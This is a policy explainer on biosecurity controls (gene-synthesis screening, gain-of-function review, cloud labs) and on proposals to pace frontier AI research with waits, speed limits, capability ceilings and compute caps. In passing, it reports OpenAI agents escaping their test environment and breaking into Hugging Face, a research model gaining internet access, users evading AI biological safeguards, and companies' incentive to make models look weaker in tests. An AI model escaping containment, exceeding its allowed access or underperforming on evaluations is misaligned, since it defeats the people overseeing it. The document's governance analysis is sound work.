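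Managed access does not cover tools that anyone can download. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool about ten times as fast as its predecessor, as open-source software, and nobody can recall the copies. Openness has benefits, since it lets other scientists test and adapt such a tool. Teran also points out that when companies keep their best tools private, outsiders find it harder to learn what those tools can do, which makes it harder to decide how to regulate them.

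People also get around the controls. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that users had evaded its biological safeguards, including those meant to block people in certain regions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm, but their evasion still shows that the safeguards have weaknesses. OpenAI tries to find such weaknesses first by offering up to $50,000 to anyone who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards with a single general method.

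Scientists told Teran that existing controls often block harmless work, and stricter ones would block more. Managed access therefore seems most worthwhile for a few unusually capable tools whose developers can afford to vet users properly. For other tools, overseers have to rely on the later steps.

### Federal review of risky projects

The U.S. government policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It replaces an approach based on lists of agents with one based on what an experiment might produce. The policy names seven outcomes:

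1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
2. disrupting helpful immune responses or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or cells it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
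7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The university team wants to change which cells a virus infects, which is the fifth outcome. Someone must still judge whether the altered virus could plausibly cause serious harm, because the ban would not apply otherwise.

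The policy creates a category of "potential" dangerous research for such cases. A project belongs there if experts would see a non-trivial chance of one of the seven outcomes, along with possible serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a review to ensure that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. The review has several stages:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might be covered and confirms the answer in writing.
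2. If it might be, the scientist works with a university panel of at least five life-science experts to weigh the risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, the scientist and the panel write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work clear of the banned outcomes.
4. A single federal body, which the policy calls an independent third-party review body, studies the papers and makes a recommendation. It should take no more than 90 days where practicable.
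5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the university panel checks at least once a year that the team is following its plan.

The review body can finish its review within 30 days if a declared emergency or a critical national-security need justifies it. Ordinary projects cannot get a faster review, however quickly their laboratories work.

A team must also keep assessing its research as results come in. If the work may have fallen into the banned category, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. This deadline is much stricter than most reporting deadlines for AI companies. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

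Most of the system depends on scientists classifying their own work correctly. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not risky, and auditors would still have to spot the problem in a false one. Given the penalties, these audits may be enough to deter carelessness, but they would miss most mistakes.

The policy takes effect in stages. It is dated 20 July, but the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to give institutions guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. Research that agencies suspended in 2025 stays suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place.

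A university that receives federal life-science funds must evaluate all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report risky work to its main federal funder every year. But the ban covers only federal money, so a donor could still pay for the work. The start-up doesn't have to report anything. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions like it to adopt similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later, but this gives little incentive to a company that doesn't want federal money.

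### Designs that stay on a computer

The July policy mostly exempts computational work, so the university team can generate any number of designs without asking the federal review body. It has to ask once it plans to make a design that would meet either definition.

A design tool can produce hundreds of candidates. The team will discard nearly all of them, and many would not work. A committee that had to review each one would never get to the few that someone wanted to build.

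The weakness is that a design is also information, which is easy to copy. Elsewhere, the policy directs scientists to consider informational risks and lists an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could itself cause harm, among the serious consequences of research. Yet a team that came across a dangerous design but did not plan to make it would fall outside the ban, and could share the file with a laboratory that takes no federal money. A modest remedy would be to require the team to restrict access to the file and tell its university, but not to require a review of the thousands of designs that give no cause for concern.

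The White House's science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including computational research. The policy gives the group no deadline, no power to stop anything and no duty to publish what it learns, though Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as a new oversight body. The science office must review the whole policy at least once every four years. At the recent pace, a frontier developer would release 16 to 24 models in four years.

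### What infectious-disease researchers object to

Many infectious-disease experts think the ban will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, argues that doctors need research on the most threatening pathogens to prevent infections, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology makes a similar case, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training than prohibit research that could help detect or treat disease.

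A second complaint is that the policy is vague. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long called for stricter control of such research, thinks it could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

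The pause that began in 2025 gives some support to these fears. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on one slow-spreading, treatable disease. Officials also halted some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen. These decisions came before the new policy, and the review body may let some of the projects resume. Still, they show that officials in a hurry can apply a broad definition very widely.

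The administration replies that some research is too dangerous to do at all. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that everyone in biomedical research must also watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders must be accountable for how they assess them. The policy allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, and reviewers must weigh the possible benefits of such work against the harm.

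This rebuts the claim that the policy bans all useful work on pathogens, but it doesn't address Lipsitch's argument. A scientist who could lose five years of funding by misjudging "substantial risk" will probably avoid borderline experiments, including good ones. The federal guidance could fix much of this by giving worked examples of experiments that do and don't pose such a risk. Universities would then send fewer harmless projects to the review body, leaving it more time for the others.

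Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asks what gap another committee is meant to fill. 虎嗅网 reports that the new body takes over a job that funding agencies used to do themselves. This could fill a gap, because an agency that has championed a line of research for years may be too attached to it to judge its dangers. But the same agencies will set up the new body, so its independence will depend on its members.

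### How suppliers screen an order

Once the university team has permission, it orders DNA. The supplier checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the order. Software compares the ordered sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA. Otherwise, a person reviews the order, questions the customer if necessary, and refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory.

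The policy of 5 November 2026 turns this from a voluntary practice into a condition of federal life-science funding, including money that arrives through another recipient. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to gain certification:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified
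- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards and maintain the list. It will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. Previously, suppliers vouched for themselves. According to 王, Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Funded laboratories that buy a benchtop synthesiser to make their own DNA must choose one that runs a job only after verified screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule covers only new machines, and Gronvall worries about the many older ones already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or exchange them, but don't have to. Gronvall also notes that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so even perfect screening would cover only part of the risk.

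Some of these requirements were already planned. The 2024 framework that the policy replaces would have lowered the screening length from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy will not be fully in force until a year after that date, but it adds outside testing and real penalties. Violations can lead to action under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

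AI tools may design harmful sequences that do not match any listed sequence, so many biosecurity experts want suppliers to also screen by predicted function.

### Buyers without federal money

The start-up can order its DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Some buyers without federal funding will have their orders screened anyway, because a supplier that has built a screening system for its federally funded customers may find it simpler to check everyone. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes this will happen. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut suppliers that do.

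The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, is the bill best placed to close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. It would apply to everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, however the buyer is funded. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write the rules and would then need to update them at least every two years.

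Several parts of the bill go beyond the November policy as NTI describes it. The bill calls for a confidential system that could detect a worrying order split among several suppliers, since no supplier can see what a customer has bought elsewhere. It provides a fast procedure for provisionally adding a sequence to the list, possibly by scanning new scientific papers automatically. It also directs NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does. These would supplement the list, and suppliers would not yet have to use them.

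The bill has provisions meant to keep the burden low. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. Suppliers would face random tests, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. A court could order a company to pay up to $750,000 in damages, or an individual up to $500,000.

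Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in making their rivals do it too, though that doesn't make them wrong. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest helping the market for independent screening services grow, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own systems.

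S. 3741 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. NTI wants the next Congress to combine it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and to also cover sales by US suppliers to foreign customers. If the combined bill became law in March 2027 and kept the one-year deadline, the rules would be due in March 2028. Until then, the supplier would decide whether to check the start-up's order.

### Europe and Britain

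The position today would be much the same if the start-up moved to Paris or London. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, issued in October 2024, is meant to reduce deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate research, but it is voluntary.

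| | US policy of November 2026 | S. 3741 | EU proposal | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Phased in until October 2027 | Bill in committee | Adoption expected in 2027 | Published; voluntary |
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Everyone selling DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | All businesses selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Nobody |
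| Outside checks | NIST tests software and suppliers | Audits and random tests | Member states audit suppliers according to risk | None required |
| Greatest penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | $750,000 for a company | 5% of yearly global revenue | None |

The EU proposal would be the toughest of the four for a large supplier. For any company with yearly revenue above $15 million, 5% of revenue is more than the $750,000 in the Senate bill. The EU proposal would also cover privately funded buyers from the start. Enforcement may be its weak point, because member states would do the audits and some will have more expertise than others. A supplier might prefer to set up in a country where inspections are rare.

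American rules also affect foreign suppliers, which must meet them to sell to the customers they cover. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and that a requirement covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders. The November policy will have a smaller effect because it covers only some US buyers. China has no national screening rule, but large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen.

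*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known nucleic acid suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the largest suppliers handle far more orders than the smallest and are more likely to screen.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% figure applied only to suppliers that screen, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would face effective screening about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which suppliers did no screening could avoid screening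 every time. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants rules and disclosures that don't reveal which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with the usual case for transparency, but a government could resolve the conflict by collecting each supplier's test results in confidence and publishing only the totals.

### Inside the cloud laboratory

The DNA then goes to the cloud laboratory. Neither the July policy nor S. 3741 has rules specifically for such laboratories. The policy still applies to the university team's work there because of its grant, but the start-up would only have to meet the operator's own requirements for customers.

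Automated laboratories can do only a narrow range of work, which provides some protection for now, but this protection will weaken as they improve. Teran expects continuous loops of design, testing and retraining within two to five years, which may remove the need for laboratory skill. Operators would do well to have controls ready before then.

A cloud laboratory should start by checking its customers. It could verify a new customer's identity, institution and purpose before accepting any work, much as a DNA supplier does. It should also find out who is behind an order from an AI agent, so that a named person remains responsible for it. Cloud laboratories also create a new problem for DNA suppliers. If a laboratory orders DNA on behalf of a customer, the supplier sees a respectable company and may never learn who designed the sequence. Earlier US health department guidance recommends verifying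 every recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*. A cloud laboratory could apply this by passing the customer's name to the supplier with the order.

Logs would let an investigator reconstruct what happened. They should record the customer's instructions, the DNA and other materials used, the results, any change that software made to the plan, and whether a person or an AI system proposed each experiment. If laboratories kept these logs for eight years, as certified suppliers must keep theirs, an investigator could follow a piece of DNA from the order to the experiment. Companies will worry about trade secrets, so the operator could hold the logs itself and release them only for an audit or a specific investigation.

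Human approval can be practical if the laboratory asks for it for each plate or round of experiments rather than each mixture. At the Ginkgo project's later pace of about eight plates a day, a person who spent ten minutes on each plate would need about 80 minutes a day. That person could not have judged each of the roughly 490 mixtures on those plates every day. Approving each round of experiments would take even less time, though the reviewer would have to understand a larger plan.

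### Machine speed or committee speed

Sequence screening is the easiest of these checks to speed up because software does most of it. The difficulty is that staff must review the orders it flags. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. Clearing these 100 harmless orders at half an hour each would take 50 hours, or about eight people reviewing for six hours a day. If automated research increased the number of orders tenfold, the supplier would need more than 80 reviewers. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the number back to about eight.

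Screening by predicted function could make this harder, since a prediction is less certain than a match with a known sequence. Suppliers would delay a lot of ordinary research if they acted on every faint suspicion, and would gain little from the new method if they acted only on the strongest ones. NIST's tests should therefore measure both false alarms and missed threats, or suppliers will have a reason to buy software that scores well on only one of them.

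Customer checks take longer, but a supplier doesn't have to repeat them for every order. Once it has verified a university laboratory, it can accept the laboratory's routine orders and check again only if something important changes, such as the type of work or the delivery address. The same approach would suit cloud laboratories and managed design tools. It relies on customers protecting their accounts, because anyone using a stolen login would be treated as the verified customer.

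Project review needs a committee because whether a possible treatment justifies a risk to people outside the laboratory depends on values as well as biology, and no software can settle that question with authority. But waiting for a committee slows automated research. If a project runs for an average of *T* days before a result requires another review, and then stops for *R* days during the review, it runs for *T*/(*T* + *R*) of the time.

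| Days of work between reviews | Running time with 90-day reviews | Running time with 30-day reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 67% | 86% |
| 60 | 40% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 40% |

A laboratory that did the same work three times as fast would move from the 60-day row to the 20-day row and spend most of the year waiting. Its scientists would face strong pressure to decide that a result did not need a review.

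Committees could avoid much of this by approving limits in advance. The university team's reviewers might agree on which parts of the virus the design tool may change, which kinds of cell the laboratory may use and which results must stop the work. Software would allow any experiment within those limits and block the rest until a person had reviewed them. The July policy leaves some room for this, because it requires a plan for keeping risky projects from producing the banned outcomes. The committee's initial review would still take up to 90 days, but the laboratory could then run many rounds of experiments without returning for approval.

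This approach works only if the reviewers choose the limits well. An experiment that stays within them can still have a surprising result, and the software will detect it only if it is measuring the right thing. Someone who understands the biology would have to regularly check what the laboratory makes, even when no alarm has sounded. At many universities this would probably fall to the biosafety officers, and Esvelt already expects the November policy to add enormously to their work.

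## Delaying or limiting the next model

A US funding agency can delay a risky biology project for 90 days while reviewers study it, but AI companies face no comparable wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, or of AI research automation in particular. By late 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had said they wanted some form of pacing.

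The value of extra time depends on how people use it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a capable agent might go wrong. Researchers can now study deception, cheating and break-ins in real systems. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The proposals can be compared with that target of one or two years.

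### What the employees' letter asked for

The word "pacing" caught on through an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Its 1,134 initial signers all worked at leading AI companies, and some were chief executives or chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By early August the number of signers had passed 1,300. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They explain in the letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

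The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not call for a stop or a pause. They also named no mechanism, speed or trigger. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. That vagueness probably made it easier for people who disagree about the details to sign. Fist and colleagues find three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to pace it is a good response. The letter gives no specific justification for any of them. Fist and colleagues see some empirical support for the first claim and think the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

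Since then, people inside and outside the companies have proposed four main instruments:

- a fixed wait before a new model may help to build its successor
- a limit on how fast capabilities may grow
- a ceiling on capabilities, which rises only when developers show that their safeguards work
- a shift of computing power from research to other uses

### How much a 90-day wait would delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a stricter rule in August, under which companies could use a model for AI research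 only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every two or three months, its researchers would be using models three or four behind the latest.

Suppose a company used to take 120 days to produce a new generation of models, and automation has cut this to 60. If a law imposes a 90-day wait and all work on the next model stops during that time, a generation takes 90 + 60 = 150 days, longer than before automation. But neither proposal would stop all work. The company could use its older model to continue working on the next one, so the delay would depend on how good the older model is.

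A generation takes 120 days of work at the old pace, and the new model lets the company do two days' work each day. If staff worked without AI during the 90-day wait, they would finish 90 days' work, then do the remaining 30 in 15 days with the new model, for a total of 105 days. With an older model that let them do 1.5 days' work each day, they would finish the whole job in 80 days, before the wait was over.

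| During the 90-day wait | Days per generation | Delay caused by the wait |
|---|---|---|
| All work stops | 150 | 90 days |
| Staff work without AI | 105 | 45 days |
| Staff use an older model (1.5 times the old pace) | 80 | 20 days |
| Staff use an older model (1.8 times the old pace) | 67 | 7 days |

In the last two rows, lengthening the wait to 180 days would not slow this generation any further, but it would slow later ones by keeping the company on the older model for longer. The example also shows that a wait does little when models improve in small steps, because the older model is then nearly as good as the new one.

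More detailed modelling gives similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate when AI would reach superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, so the two sets of results aren't independent, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait would provide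 about a third of the lower end of Amodei's "year or two".

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude following once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days if all capability research stopped during each one. Lifland views the wait more favorably because it will at least give the company some practice.

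*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay them longer, by two to four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

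### Writing a wait that companies can't evade

A company could start the waiting period with a weak, half-trained version of a model and then swap in a better one. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. A later version would have a different fingerprint and need its own wait. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait, with a minimum capability level so that it didn't apply to lots of harmless models. In an emergency, such as a model already doing damage, the auditor could end the wait early for a specific version needed to deal with it.

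The proposal would let the company keep training during the wait. Blocking training too would cause a longer delay, but annawang worries that companies would then submit fewer versions for testing and save up improvements, making a sudden jump when training resumed.

annawang would start with 10 days and possibly work up to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise in large groups of agents, take time to find. The length also determines which outside checks are possible. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks plus another to publish, so an evaluation like it would fit into 90 days but not 60, and certainly not 14. A wait in which nobody tests the model still slows the research a little, but it wastes most of the opportunity.

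### Limiting the rate of improvement

A speed limit would directly limit the pace of progress, whether it came from automation, more staff or more chips. In his September essay, Amodei calls on companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warns that some kinds of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.

Anthropic's capability index shows how such a limit might work. The company's models used to gain about 15 points a year and have recently gained about 29. If a rule allowed only 15 points a year, then after a model that gained ten points, the company would have to wait eight months before using one that gained ten more. At the recent pace, that gain would take about four months.

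A speed limit is difficult to apply because a company learns a model's score only after building it. If the score is too high, the sensible response is to keep the model out of use until the limit rises to that score. The speed limit would then act as a wait that is longer for larger jumps. This is better than a fixed wait because the largest jumps need the most checking, but it would also give companies a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. The wide range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that companies would dispute the score every time.

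Lifland and colleagues would use capability scores less directly. The government would measure progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including some private tests that companies couldn't train for. If progress were too fast, the government would reduce the share of computing power that companies could spend on research. A mistaken score would make that share somewhat too high or too low, and officials could correct it at the next measurement.

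### A ceiling that rises with the safeguards

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei's November essay includes a similar idea, in which the government could block both releases and internal training when the risk is unacceptable.

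A ceiling has the advantage of lasting until the safeguards are ready, whether that takes a month or five years, rather than for an arbitrary period. It also gives companies a strong reason to work on safeguards. But someone has to decide which safeguards are adequate, and here the companies are proposing to agree on that among themselves.

Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which outside assessors estimate the danger and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. They consider this close to the ideal regime but hard to run competently. The choice of maximum matters a great deal because a 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99^12). No one can currently measure such risks well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%.

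### Perplexity as a yardstick

A ceiling needs a scale to measure against, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. His paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most new abilities come from a single underlying process, a model getting better at predicting text, and that companies should therefore track how well it predicts.

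A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Companies usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 means 50%.

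Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would commit to limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross the first until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a replacement for the present monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

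Perplexity has three advantages over benchmark scores. Better predictors keep getting better scores, so the measure doesn't saturate like a test with a fixed set of questions. It also works regardless of how much of the research AI is doing. And researchers can use it after the first stage of training to forecast a model's strength before starting the second.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one. A limit that looked distant in 2025 could be close by now, although models aren't necessarily improving seven times as fast, because ability doesn't change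 in proportion to loss.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the attempt to find shared measures, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss.

- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902), yet scored 137 to o3's 149.
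- A company can change the figure by altering how it arranges the training or formats the test.
- A cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model capable.

Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike the measure. Kaplan's examples are still convincing, especially the one comparing two OpenAI models. The token problem is fairly easy to fix by measuring loss per character instead. A shared test text would fix the problem of companies using their own code, if an independent body kept the text secret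 and ran the tests.

Ivanov quantifies the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for frontier developers, but if it held, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Anthropic, now moving at 1.9 times its old pace, would return to about that pace. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

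Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right, and Pachocki's wording allows for it, so the two companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both have said much less about the harder question of what milestone would let a company pass a limit.

### Moving computing power out of research

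Fist and colleagues propose moving computing power and staff out of the riskiest automated research but don't specify amounts. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

To avoid arguments over which projects count as safety research, auditors would check only that the company published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company could still use the 25% to make its models more capable, but it would be giving the discoveries to its competitors.

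Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a simpler cap on the share of computing power used for research that increases capabilities. In their illustration, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, nearly three times the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait.

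Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, offers a partial check from outside the AI Futures Project. Cutting research compute from 64% to 19% leaves 30% of it, and 0.3^0.45 is about 0.58, so software would improve at a little under 60% of its former speed if researchers worked as before. The slowdown would be larger in practice, because AI does part of the researchers' work and needs compute for it, and because the cap would also shrink training runs. A cap would clearly have a substantial effect, but an estimate as exact as "a year" shouldn't be taken too seriously.

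elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research at once, while a wait matters more as models improve and the company has more to lose by using an old one.

Enforcing either a delay or a limit requires someone to check what a company's computers are doing. Otherwise, the company could observe a delay in its main data centre and break it in another that nobody inspects. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. This would be worth doing even without a cap, because it would also show how automated the research has become.

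### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies can choose to pause their own AI development. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, covered some reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks. In a broader second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

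*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed at OpenAI. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough. It reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

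These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company can't interrupt such expensive work. They also show that a short pause can be useful for repairing a specific fault, which is how OpenAI used the time. They are less informative about pacing, because both responded to something that had already gone wrong, OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and together they lasted only about 25 days. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the first pause, so it could evidently stop some of its training and remain competitive.

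### The case against pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. The charge has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and writes risk reports, so making both compulsory would be a small burden for it and a large one for a newcomer. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, which does not suggest that investors expected the company to make a sacrifice.

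Sacks's complaint applies to some policies more than others. Delaying models that advance the frontier, or capping research by the largest developers, would mainly restrict the leaders and give smaller companies a chance to catch up. Lawmakers could address much of the complaint by exempting companies well behind the frontier and having someone other than the leading developers draft the details. The political response has been cool so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

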